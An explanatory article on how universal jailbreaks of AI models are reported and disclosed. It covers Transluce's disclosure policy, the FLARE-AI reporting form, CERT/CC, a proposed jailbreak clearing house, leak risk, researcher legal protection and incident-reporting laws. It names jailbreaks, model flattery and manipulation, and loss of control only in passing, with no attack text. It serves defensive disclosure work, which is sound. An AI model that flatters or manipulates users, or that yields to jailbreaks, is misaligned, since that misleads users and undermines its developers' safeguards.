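Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Transluce notifies the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is working in good faith on a fix. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. It handles problems such as flattery or manipulation separately, because a company may have no quick fix for them and customers may be safer if they know.

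Transluce may leave out details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models. It may also withhold some attacks so that it can test the repair on them later. This is especially useful for jailbreaks, because a patch may miss close variants of the reported examples. Transluce acknowledges a large gap in the policy, which is that a non-disclosure agreement may override it when a developer grants special access under one.

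### One report to many companies

Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every affected company has to do most of the work alone. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, which is more than the cost of the six hours of expert work it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

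Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found very little consistency. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients rarely passed reports on. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It has six required fields, and extra questions appear only when they apply. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. Its designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through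 it.

One of its connections is to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note and issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw. A CVE number would help people track a flaw in a product built on a model. It suits a jailbreak less well, because it is not obvious how to divide a technique with millions of variants into separate entries.

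Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would check the identities of the people who report jailbreaks, grade the jailbreaks against a common rubric, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish and would pay them from a fund supplied by the companies. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them, which are the figures needed to estimate a jailbreak's half-life. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't publish how much they use the agreement.

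Sharing a jailbreak report makes it more likely to leak. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, sending it to 12 gives an 11% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹²). A clearing house that stores many working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. It could reduce both risks by sending each company only enough to reproduce the problem on its own model, and by deleting the prompts once the problem is fixed.

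### Legal protection and duties to report

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the company's terms of use, and the account controls that slow attackers can also close researchers' accounts. Companies often promise not to sue people who report software flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company's reporting programme excludes them. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell only one of the affected companies. They offer legal wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research, and call for a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports. This protection costs a company little. It is harder to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, though an identity check before testing would help.

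Companies' legal duties to report mostly apply after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. These incidents include deaths or injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and a separate article puts a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A serious incident means actual harm, for example to someone's health or to critical infrastructure.

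Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, even if no one has reported harm. The act covers products rather than services as such, so it often won't apply to a model that customers can reach only through a company's servers.

California's law would not normally require a company to report a universal jailbreak that it patches before anyone gets hurt. Governments then depend on voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's commitment to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, or on another company telling them, as happened with Fable 5.
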